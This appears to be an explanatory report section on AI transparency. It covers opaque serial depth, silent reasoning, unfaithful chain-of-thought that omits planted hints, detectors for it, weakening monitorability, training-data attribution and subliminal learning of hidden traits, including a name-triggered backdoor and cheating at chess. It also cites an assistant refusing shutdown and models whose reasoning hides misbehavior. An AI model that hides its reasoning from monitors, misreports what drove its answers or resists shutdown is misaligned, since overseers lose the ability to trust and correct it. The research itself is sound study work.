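A model can only run a calculation for so long without leaving a written trace. Suppose a model has 60 layers and a problem needs 300 layers' worth of work, with each step depending on the one before. The model needs five passes, so it has to write at least four tokens before the answer. Those tokens also carry much less information than the model's hidden states. One token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold 32,768 bits.

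The limit applies only to steps that must happen in order. A model can do a lot of work in parallel in a single pass, such as checking an application against thousands of patterns, without writing any of it down.

### Counting the steps between two readable points

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made this argument quantitative using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest run of sequential computation between two points a person can read. In an ordinary chatbot, the readable points are the tokens.

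Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the network into elementary operations instead of counting layers, which would be too crude because an attention layer involves more steps than a simple weighted sum. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to a single number. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so only the longest chain of dependent operations counts.

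Their worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- **First hidden layer:** each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 2.
- **Second hidden layer:** each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step), adds up the four results (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
- **Output:** the network multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them up (2 steps), which makes 3.

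The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding four numbers takes two steps because the network can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, so adding a thousand numbers takes ten.

The formal definition asks for the shallowest way to compute the same function:

depth(f) = the smallest value, over all circuits that compute f, of the circuit's longest path

A circuit here is a network of elementary operations. The definition excludes circuits vastly larger than the model, because otherwise a huge table listing the right output for every possible input would make any function look shallow.

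Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably infeasible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count the steps in a circuit they already know, which is the model as its developers designed it. Some other circuit might need fewer steps, so every such count is an upper bound. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, the bound is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, log₂ T is 17, so the bound is 11,322 + 340 = 11,662. Doubling the length of the text would add only 20 steps.

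Brown-Cohen and colleagues published an automatic calculator that gives a depth of 14,856 for the same model, 27% more than their count by hand. The figure is higher because the calculator misses some shortcuts, such as treating a constant as one more term in a sum instead of adding it afterwards.

Neither figure measures how much reasoning the model does. Many of the steps only add up long sums, and the model may never have learned in training to use the rest well. The large models in the multi-hop tests described earlier mostly failed at four or more hops from memory, even though a few lookups seem to fit easily into thousands of steps.

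### Designs with longer unreadable stretches

Some designs let information return to earlier layers, or pass from token to token, without going through text. The table shows how Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect depth to grow in each case. L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of the vectors. The last column gives a simplified example with 50 layers and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, counting each layer or move to the next token as one step.

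| Design | Depth grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) | 50 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 1,050 |
| Reasoning in continuous vectors | L × T × (log T + log D) | 50,000 |
| Persistent unreadable memory | no limit set by L, T or D | no limit |

A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next within the same layer, so moving to the next token adds a step to the chain of computation, just as moving up a layer does. The network can therefore carry a calculation through the entire text without writing any of it down.

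In continuous reasoning, the model feeds its last hidden state straight back into the first layer instead of choosing a word at the end of each pass, so a thousand "thoughts" amount to a thousand full passes in a row. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that nobody can read these hidden states. If the logit lens could reliably translate them into words, the depth of unreadable computation would fall back to that of a standard transformer.

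Persistent memory removes the limit altogether if it stores vectors. A model can work on vectors saved from an earlier conversation and store the result for the next, so any item in the memory may have an arbitrarily long computation behind it. A memory made of ordinary text would not increase the depth.

Another drawback of continuous reasoning for an investigator is that its steps don't seem to follow one another in order. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared small models that reason in text with small models that reason in six vectors. They changed one step at a time and measured how much this shifted the model's prediction of the right answer at each later step. In the text models, the strongest influence mostly ran from each step to the next. In the vector models, it often skipped steps, and in one of the two designs it often ran from an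 early step straight to the last.

Someone who worked backwards from the sixth vector to the fifth and then the fourth could therefore miss the step that mattered most. Li and colleagues tested which steps the answer depended on by setting single vectors to zero, a method with the drawbacks described earlier. On school maths problems, setting a vector to zero changed the answer in 10–20% of cases or more for several models. The models had at most about 4 billion parameters.

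### A model that revises a whole draft

DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly until the text settles. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this makes the model's reasoning harder to follow.

The model passes two things from one revision to the next. One is the current draft, which anyone can read. The other is a vector for each position in the draft:

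vector = sum over all tokens of (probability of the token × the token's own vector)

Suppose the model gives "refused" a probability of 0.6 and "approved" a probability of 0.4 at some position. The vector combines both words in those proportions, but the draft can show only one, so the model can keep using an alternative that a reader of the draft would never see.

The depth of DiffusionGemma depends almost entirely on whether those vectors count as readable:

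| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, the ordinary counterpart | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read the vectors | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The largest figure assumes the worst case of 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut the depth to about a third. Because all three figures are upper bounds, the true ratio could be higher or lower than 28.6. The bounds also don't rank models by ability. Gemma 4 31B is larger than the 26B model but has a bound of only 13,750.

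Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors are readable by discarding most of their content. They kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only the tokens with a probability of at least 3%. With either rule, the model did as well as before on maths, science and programming tests. They then examined the remaining tokens on 800 real chatbot prompts. With the 3% rule, most matched the word that ended up at that position, a similar word, or a word that ended up nearby. With the eight-token rule, many made no sense, because once the model is nearly certain of one word, the other seven are arbitrary.

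This is good evidence for the lower figure in this model, but Engels and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to others. The formula above pulls the vectors towards those of real words. A model without that step, or with much more training that rewards only correct answers, might produce vectors that nobody can read.

Readable drafts don't necessarily show how the model got from one to the next. Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency, which means understanding the intermediate snapshots, from algorithmic transparency, which means being able to reconstruct the process from them. Algorithmic transparency is harder to achieve in a diffusion model because every word can change at every revision, and later words can influence earlier ones. For example, a finished letter might give three reasons and end with "we must refuse". If "refuse" appeared in the second draft and the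 reasons only in the ninth, the model may have found the reasons to fit the decision, even though the letter presents the decision as following from the reasons. The researchers found early evidence of such non-chronological reasoning. However, DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's text.

### Who decides what is readable

A measure that can change 26-fold with one judgement needs a rule for making that judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone, or whether training pushed the content there towards human-written text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule that developers can apply before they train a model. A point counts as readable only if

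- the model began by learning to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images;
- it can output only tokens that got their meaning from that early training;
- nobody has altered the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data.

The rule excludes continuous vectors and sums of several token vectors, so DiffusionGemma's weighted mixtures seem to fail it. The model would then have the higher figure, despite the evidence that people can read the mixtures.

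The rule is also lenient in ignoring ordinary later training, even training that makes the written reasoning illegible, because Sheffield and colleagues want a number that depends only on the design. A low depth therefore means that the model has to use text for long calculations, but it does not guarantee that people will understand the text.

By this measure, depth has grown slowly in open models in recent years, roughly in line with the number of layers. For closed models, outsiders depend on what developers disclose. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*). Such a model runs some of its layers more than once before it writes a token, which adds depth without adding layers. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier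 models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, looping hasn't changed depth by an order of magnitude.

### How much models do without writing

A model's depth limits how much it could work out without writing. To find out how much models actually can, researchers forbid them to write any reasoning and see which questions they can still answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models this way, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of questions about maths, programming, general knowledge and other subjects.

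They measured difficulty by how long a person needs for each question with pen, paper and a calculator. Some of these times came from existing data or small trials, and the rest were estimates by a language model, Claude Opus 4.7. For each AI model they fitted a curve that relates difficulty to success, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs to answer a question, k sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as t increases, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 3 minutes and k is 1, the model correctly answers 67% of questions that take a person 1.5 minutes and 33% of those that take 6 minutes.

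GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Since 2019 the horizon has doubled about every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. As a check that doesn't rely on human times, the researchers also measured each question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed to solve it. On that scale GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days.

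An earlier study of software tasks found a doubling time of 182 days for models that write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to the years since GPT-4, when most of the progress came from written reasoning. Progress of this kind is better for tracing decisions than progress in reasoning that models don't write out.

The three-minute figure is a lower bound on silent reasoning, because models that normally reason in writing rarely have to answer at once, and a better way of asking might improve their results. But some questions test recall more than reasoning, which pushes the figure up. The study measures what models can do silently, not how often they reason silently when free to write.

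Newer tests suggest that models may already be improving faster than the trend predicts. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its steps, solved maths problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the same tests reached about 6 minutes. These estimates cover one subject and use a different group of people, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 3 minutes. But at a doubling time of 373 days, going from 6 minutes to 40 should have taken almost three years.

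Three minutes may already be enough to make the decisions people most want to trace. Ward and colleagues mention deciding whether to comply with an instruction or which of several options to take. A loan officer with the figures in front of her could refuse an application in that time.

### Hints that the text leaves out

If a model can decide without writing out its reasons, the reasons it writes may have little to do with the decision. Researchers test this by adding something to the prompt that is likely to sway the answer. Suppose a model answers B to a question. When they ask again with a stray piece of metadata that gives the answer as C, the model switches to C. The metadata almost certainly caused the switch. If the model derives C from the facts of the question in its written reasoning and never mentions the metadata, that reasoning is not an accurate record of how it reached C.

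The 2026 benchmark BonaFide contains such cases from ten models. The hints point to wrong answers and take six forms, including a user's opinion, an error message and information that the model was not authorised to use. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used 1,016 texts from BonaFide in which the model's answer followed the hint. In 889 of them (87.5%), the reasoning left the hint out or credited the answer to an invented source.

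That rate covers only answers that followed a hint, so it doesn't mean that seven in eight chains of thought are false. In FaithCoT-Bench, which has no planted hints, experts judged 29% of 1,304 chains of thought unfaithful, ranging from 23% for algebra to 40% for biomedical questions. The texts came from four models, the newest of which was Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. These labels can miss unfaithful reasoning, because the experts relied on visible signs, such as a step that doesn't support the conclusion, and a smooth explanation that conceals the real reason would pass as faithful.

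The hint experiments are the closer parallel to a refused loan. If an applicant's postcode changed the decision, the model might still write two sensible sentences about her debt, and readers would have no reason to doubt them.

### When the answer depends on the writing

Copying a hint takes so little computation that a model can do it in a single pass, so its written reasoning doesn't have to reflect how it reached the answer. Defenders of written reasoning reply that the text is far more reliable when the model can't solve the task without it. For example, a model that has to add up forty payments in writing needs to write down the correct subtotals, because later passes have no other way to get them.

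Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe two sets of experiments from 2025 that tested this. Researchers chose tasks that models could do well only with a chain of thought, then looked for prompts that would get a model to complete the task while keeping a monitor from noticing what it was doing. The models struggled to do both. This supports the reply fairly strongly, since the researchers were looking for failures.

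It doesn't rule out concealment by a model trained specifically to do it. In theory a transformer can hide a computation in text that looks entirely innocent, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning would produce a model that does this.

The argument from necessity also covers fewer tasks as models improve. A model may solve in a single pass this year a problem that required written steps last year, and it may keep writing out the steps when it no longer needs them. The text would look the same in either case. An investigator relying on the text should therefore check whether the model can give the same answer without it. If it can, the text may still be accurate, but the argument from necessity no longer supports it.

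### Comparing the text with the computation

Two methods from 2026 look for unfaithful reasoning in a model's internal states as well as its text. One of them, VERITAS, by Wang and colleagues, divides a chain of thought into five stages and uses the Jacobian lens to read words from the hidden states at each stage and layer. It learns which of these words distinguish faithful from unfaithful texts by comparing pairs of texts on the same question. The readings from faithful texts stayed close to the material in the question, with words such as "text", "provided" and "assess", and words about checking became more common towards the end. The readings from unfaithful texts soon shifted to words about explaining and reporting. A simple classifier uses these patterns to judge whether new texts are faithful.

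*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution graphs instead. Its method, CIE-Scorer, picks a few informative tokens in each sentence and traces a small graph around them in Llama 3.1 8B. It then builds two maps of how the sentences relate to each other, one from the internal graphs and one from the model's representation of the sentences. The further apart the maps are, the more likely the text is to be unfaithful. Tracing only selected tokens keeps the computation manageable. A rival method that traced every token ran out of memory on two of the four data sets.

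Both papers report results on the four parts of FaithCoT-Bench. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts, so guessing scores 50%.

| Questions | Texts that experts labelled faithful | CIE-Scorer, accuracy | VERITAS with Llama, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Common misconceptions | 72% | 78% | 77% |
| Algebra | 77% | 77–78% | 72% |
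| Biomedical | 60% | 77–78% | 62% |

(Shen and colleagues give two slightly different figures for algebra and for biomedical questions, because two of their tables swap them.)

The first column is also the accuracy of a detector that calls every text faithful. CIE-Scorer improves on this baseline only a little on logic and algebra, but much more on biomedical questions. The comparison is rough because Shen and colleagues used only Llama's texts, which may have a different share of faithful ones. CIE-Scorer does find many of the unfaithful texts, all of which the baseline would miss.

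VERITAS did better on the planted hints of BonaFide, with a balanced accuracy of 85% using Qwen3 and 88% using Llama. Over all five data sets, it averaged 0.749 and 0.737, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best alternative on each model. Language models that judged only the text averaged about 0.58 and 0.50, close to chance. The readings from inside the model evidently add information that those models did not get from the text.

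What they add is less clear. VERITAS feeds the finished text to Llama or Qwen and records how that model processes it, but a different model usually wrote the text. If Gemini wrote the explanation, Llama's hidden states can't show what happened inside Gemini. The method may have learned to recognise a style of reasoning that tends to go with unfaithfulness. CIE-Scorer does use the model that produced the text, but it learned from the experts' labels, so it also depends on the visible signs they relied on.

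Neither is accurate enough to settle an individual case. Suppose a bank checks 1,000 explanations, 300 of them unfaithful, with a detector that classifies 75% of each kind correctly. It flags 225 unfaithful explanations and misses the other 75. It also flags 175 faithful ones, so 44% of its warnings are false alarms. The bank could use the warnings to choose which cases to examine with patching or an attribution graph, but it couldn't use the detector's result to assure an applicant that her explanation was faithful.

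### Whether written reasoning is becoming less informative

The latest evidence suggests that models' written reasoning will reveal less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that make a chain of thought less useful to a monitor: solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better in pretraining tend to be better at solving problems without written reasoning, as do models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the written reasoning. OpenAI's researchers consider both abilities imperfect measures of what a monitor would miss, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

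If they are right about basic training, the problem is hard to avoid, because predicting text well is also much of what makes models capable. draganover makes the same connection and wants all leading developers to publish how the two measures change together.

AISI reaches a similar conclusion from its own tests of models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. Recent models are better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they still have difficulty doing so over very long texts. Because the tests used explicit instructions, they don't show how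 often models leave content out unprompted. OpenAI's documentation for Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, acknowledges that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than that of earlier models.

Developers may be able to reverse part of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning helps a reader predict its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning other training had made less revealing, and monitoring improved in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning was still intact. However, this reward alone gives a model no reason to mention a hint that led it to an answer, because reasoning that derives C from the facts and leaves out the metadata still predicts the answer C perfectly well.

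## Tracing an answer back to training data

None of the methods described so far explains how the model got its weights. An attribution graph might trace a refusal to a feature for a certain postcode, but it can't show why the model has that feature. The weights come from training, in which software repeatedly adjusts them to make the model's predictions fit a set of examples. If those examples included a thousand old refusals from one district, those refusals are among the causes of the new one.

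The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it and compare the answers. Doing this for a million examples takes a million training runs, and it still misses joint effects. If two examples teach the model the same thing, removing either one alone changes nothing, as in the OR gate. Shapley values would account for this, but as Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bergson*, calculating them exactly takes a training run for every possible subset of the data, which is infeasible even for tiny datasets. Naming the examples most similar to the new case is no substitute, because large models rarely interpolate between their examples in the strict sense.

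### What the 6 contributed

Influence functions estimate an example's effect without retraining. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. The loss is a number that measures how badly a model predicts an example, and training tries to make the average loss small. For a model trained on N examples, the formula is

influence of example z on output f = −(gradient of f) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on z)

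estimated change in f if we remove z = −influence ÷ N

The rightmost term, the gradient of the loss on z, measures how strongly the example pushes on each weight. H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse converts the push into a change in the weights, which is small where the loss curves sharply. The gradient of f then converts that change into a change in the output.

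Take a model with a single weight, θ, which it gives as its prediction for everything. The loss on an example z is (θ − z)² ÷ 2. Trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the model predicts their mean, 3. To estimate what the 6 contributed, we need three quantities:

- the gradient of the loss on the 6, which is 3 − 6 = −3;
- the Hessian, which is 1;
- the gradient of the output, which is also 1, because the output is θ itself.

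The influence is −(1 × 1 × −3) = 3, so the formula estimates that removing the 6 changes the prediction by −3 ÷ 3 = −1. The actual prediction without the 6 is the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5, so the true change is −1.5.

The estimate is too small because it is first-order, like attribution patching, but here the small change is to a training example's weight. The formula measures how fast the prediction changes with the weight of the 6 when all three numbers count equally, then assumes that rate stays constant until the weight reaches zero. But the 1 and the 2 make up a larger share of the total as the weight of the 6 falls, so the prediction drops increasingly fast. The same assumption gives a rise of 1 for adding a second 6, but the true rise is 0.75. The error shrinks with more data. For the mean of a thousand numbers, the estimated effect of removing one is off by only 0.1%.

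### From one weight to 52 billion

Neural networks cause other errors, which more data doesn't fix. The formula assumes that there is one best set of weights and that training has reached it. Large networks have many equally good sets, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have no inverse.

The full curvature table would also be impossibly large, with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues nevertheless applied the method to language models of that size in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The largest models it had been applied to before were image models with 300 million weights. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from much smaller tables, and they applied it only to the MLP layers.

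One of their test cases was an AI assistant that refuses to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text they found was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Another influential text described a man close to death in a desert. Neither shared much wording with the assistant's answer. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top texts mostly repeated short strings from the answer. One was about a coalition government that had "no right to continue existing".

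Influence was spread over many texts, which suggests that the models don't usually answer by reciting a few memorised passages. A list of the top ten texts therefore leaves out most of the cause and is a poor audit trail. The estimates were also surprisingly sensitive to word order. A text had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer.

Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some texts with even more influence. They also studied models that had received only basic training, although the assistant's answer came from a model with further training. To get around the problem with the Hessian, they instead estimated how a model would shift if someone nudged it towards one extra example while keeping its other outputs close to what they were. They checked their estimates against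 this shift, but didn't test whether the shift matches what happens when a developer retrains the model.

### Following training step by step

A newer approach follows the steps that training took, rather than assuming that training has finished. Suppose a model starts by predicting 0 and is then trained on 1, 2 and 6, in that order. Each step moves its prediction halfway to the new number, so the prediction goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 1.25, then to 3.625.

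The last step added 2.375, all of it due to the 6. The 2 had added 0.75, but the last step halved this, so 0.375 remains. The 1 had added 0.5, and two later steps each halved that, which leaves 0.125. If we skip any one of the three numbers and train again, the prediction falls by exactly the amount calculated for that number. If we skip both the 1 and the 2, it falls by 0.625, which is more than the 0.5 we get by adding their separate effects.

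*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does the same calculation for real networks. The method saves the model's state during training, then works backwards from the answer through every update to find how much each example's weight affected the result. It relies on an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

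Ilyas and Engstrom also narrowed the question to how one particular model would have turned out with different data, which suits someone contesting that model's decision. Two training runs on the same data normally give different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Earlier methods could at best predict what an average new model would do. MAGIC fixes all the random choices, so it can estimate the effect on a particular model.

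### Checking the estimates against retrained models

To test a method that estimates how training examples affect an answer, researchers remove a random 1% of the examples, retrain the model, and record how its loss on a test question changes. They repeat this for many random subsets, and for each one they add up the method's estimated effects of the removed examples. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes, where 1 means that both rank the subsets in the same order.

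MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, an open language model that Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned to follow instructions. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.) Existing methods scored about 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma. Quirke and colleagues then compared four methods on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, using 400 retrained models:

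| Method | What it follows | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Training divided into a few segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model only | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model only, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Grosse and colleagues used the EK-FAC approximation. A score of 0.26 in a much smaller model is a good reason to treat their lists of influential texts as leads, although it doesn't show that their spaceship scene was irrelevant.

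A practical test also supported MAGIC's estimates. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on texts that include biosecurity knowledge and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its answers on the subject. When they retrained it without the top 10% of tokens, its loss on biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

This accuracy requires three to five times as much computation per answer as training the model once, so a bank with a thousand refusals a month would need the equivalent of at least 3,000 training runs a month to trace them all. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues reduce the computation in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) by tracing well-chosen mixtures of questions instead of one question at a time. With 100 backward passes for 500 questions, their best method scored 0.45 on images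 and 0.55 on short stories, compared with 0.91 and 0.995 for tracing every question separately.

MAGIC also becomes less accurate when researchers remove as much as a fifth of the data, because it extrapolates in a straight line, as the older formula does. It works only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the data, which developers may have to arrange in advance. It also needs the saved states, but companies usually release only a model's final weights, so outsiders can use it only on fine-tuning they have done themselves. The near-perfect scores for language models all come from fine-tuning, so nobody has shown that the method can trace an answer to the vast body of text used in a large model's basic training.

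A high score doesn't rule out joint causes either, because the test adds up separate effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example that amounts to two OR gates joined by an AND gate. The output is 1 if the model has seen group 1 or group 2 of the training data, and also group 3 or group 4. If we remove one group at a time, each has a measured effect of zero.

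Other tests check whether a method ranks documents known to support a fact above the rest. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes these from retraining tests and reports that redundant documents lower performance. The two kinds of test can reasonably give different results. If fifty documents state that Austin is the capital of Texas, each supports the answer, but a model retrained without one of them will still give it.

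### Where the same words occur

Searching for matching text takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a language model's output back to trillions of tokens of training data. It finds the longest passages in the output that occur word for word in the data, then ranks the documents that contain them. A sorted index keeps the search fast, because search time grows only with the logarithm of the amount of text.

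A match proves that the words were in the training data. That can settle a dispute about copying, or show that the model could have learned a false statement from its training data. It doesn't show that the matching document caused the answer. For example, the sentence "We regret to inform you that your application was unsuccessful" must occur in thousands of documents, and a model that had never seen one particular copy would still write it.

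The search also misses causes that share no wording with the answer. It would not have found the spaceship scene for the assistant that refused to be shut down, but it might well have found the text about the coalition government. Even light editing can hide a true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, for example "income" changed to "salary". OLMoTrace beat a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the rival on a measure of how high the true source ranks, because each new name cuts a long match into short pieces that many documents share.

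### When the data came from another model

Text matching and influence functions both start from the model's own training data, but some of that data may be an older model's output. For example, the model described earlier, which predicts the mean of 1, 2 and 6, outputs 3. A second model that learns from this 3 and a new observation, 5, predicts their mean, 4.

Without the 6, the first model would have predicted 1.5, and the second would have predicted (1.5 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3.25. The 6 therefore raised the second model's prediction by 0.75, but an investigator who searches that model's data will find only a 3 and a 5. Even a perfect influence method can trace this increase back only as far as the 3.

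The 3 can be traced further back if someone knows which model produced it and still has that model's training data. Removing the 6 from that data changes the first model's output by an estimated −1, and each unit of change in that output changes the second model's prediction by 0.5. Multiplying the two gives an estimated change of −0.5, compared with a true change of −0.75. Each additional model adds another factor to the product and another error from the first-order approximation.

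Methods for real networks have only begun to handle multiple training stages. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025) extends influence functions to models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned. Its comparison of estimation accuracy covers only a single stage in a tiny model, where EK-FAC scored 0.61, or 0.52 when it used only the MLP layers, as Grosse and colleagues did. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights, whereas a model that learns from another model's text receives only the text, and the two models may belong to different companies.

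### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

The 3 at least looks like something that could have affected the answer. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the design:

1. A "teacher" model receives a hidden instruction such as "You love owls."
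2. Researchers ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard every reply that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
3. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists.
4. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student model often names the teacher's favourite animal as its own. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, students learned from 25,800 number lists written by a teacher model that favoured cats. One student named the cat as its favourite 87% of the time, although the word never appeared in this training data.

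Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed from teacher to student when both came from the same base model, but not when their bases differed, as with a GPT-4.1 teacher and a Qwen student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's residual stream in a direction that makes the teacher talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to write the same numbers ends up with a similar shift, and therefore the preference. The same direction would mean something else in a model with a different base.

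Two interventions support this. Removing the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers almost entirely prevented its students from acquiring the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference. So the single direction accounts for most of the effect, though possibly not all of it.

A shared starting point turns out to help a great deal without being strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small Pythia models that had different things in common. They counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any student in a control group, and measured how far the probability had risen in those students:

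| What teacher and student shared | Students above all controls | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect between unrelated models is usually tiny, but in one case the probability rose by 61 percentage points. The strongest such results often required training the student for so long that it got worse at predicting ordinary text, so they may overstate the practical risk.

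Subliminal learning depends on how the student is trained as well as on its starting weights. Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition sets how many independent changes it can make. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues showed that the peak came from using learning rates that didn't suit every rank. With suitable rates, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily as the rank increased. Training all the weights produced the effect only with far more data.

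Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on context. They trained a student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, with an opening instruction that called the student ChatGPT. The student then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen. An auditor who tested the student only under the second instruction would wrongly conclude that nothing had passed from the teacher.

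Preferences for animals are harmless, but other traits can spread the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student, trained on number lists containing no names or French, answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and none with a man's name. A lender's model could in principle acquire a rule about women in the same way, and nobody reading its training data would see it. In another experiment, a teacher that cheated at a computer chess task passed on the habit through numbers. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

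The numbers contain a signal that people can't read. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers in random order, keeping how often each number occurred. In three Pythia models, the random lists preserved 40–92% of the effect, so much of it came from a slight excess of some numbers across the whole data set rather than from any single list. In OLMo, another family of models, they preserved only 5–36%, which suggests that the order of the numbers mattered more there.

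First-order influence estimates can detect this kind of signal. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They trained a model on random numbers and estimated how far each number pushed it towards naming, say, the elephant as its favourite animal. They then trained a fresh copy, skipping the numbers that pushed the other way, and its stated preference changed. The result is preliminary, and the numbers that worked differed between models, even between versions of one model trained from different random starting points. But it shows that an influence estimate can identify causes that a human reader or a text search would miss.

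### What a record of origin can establish

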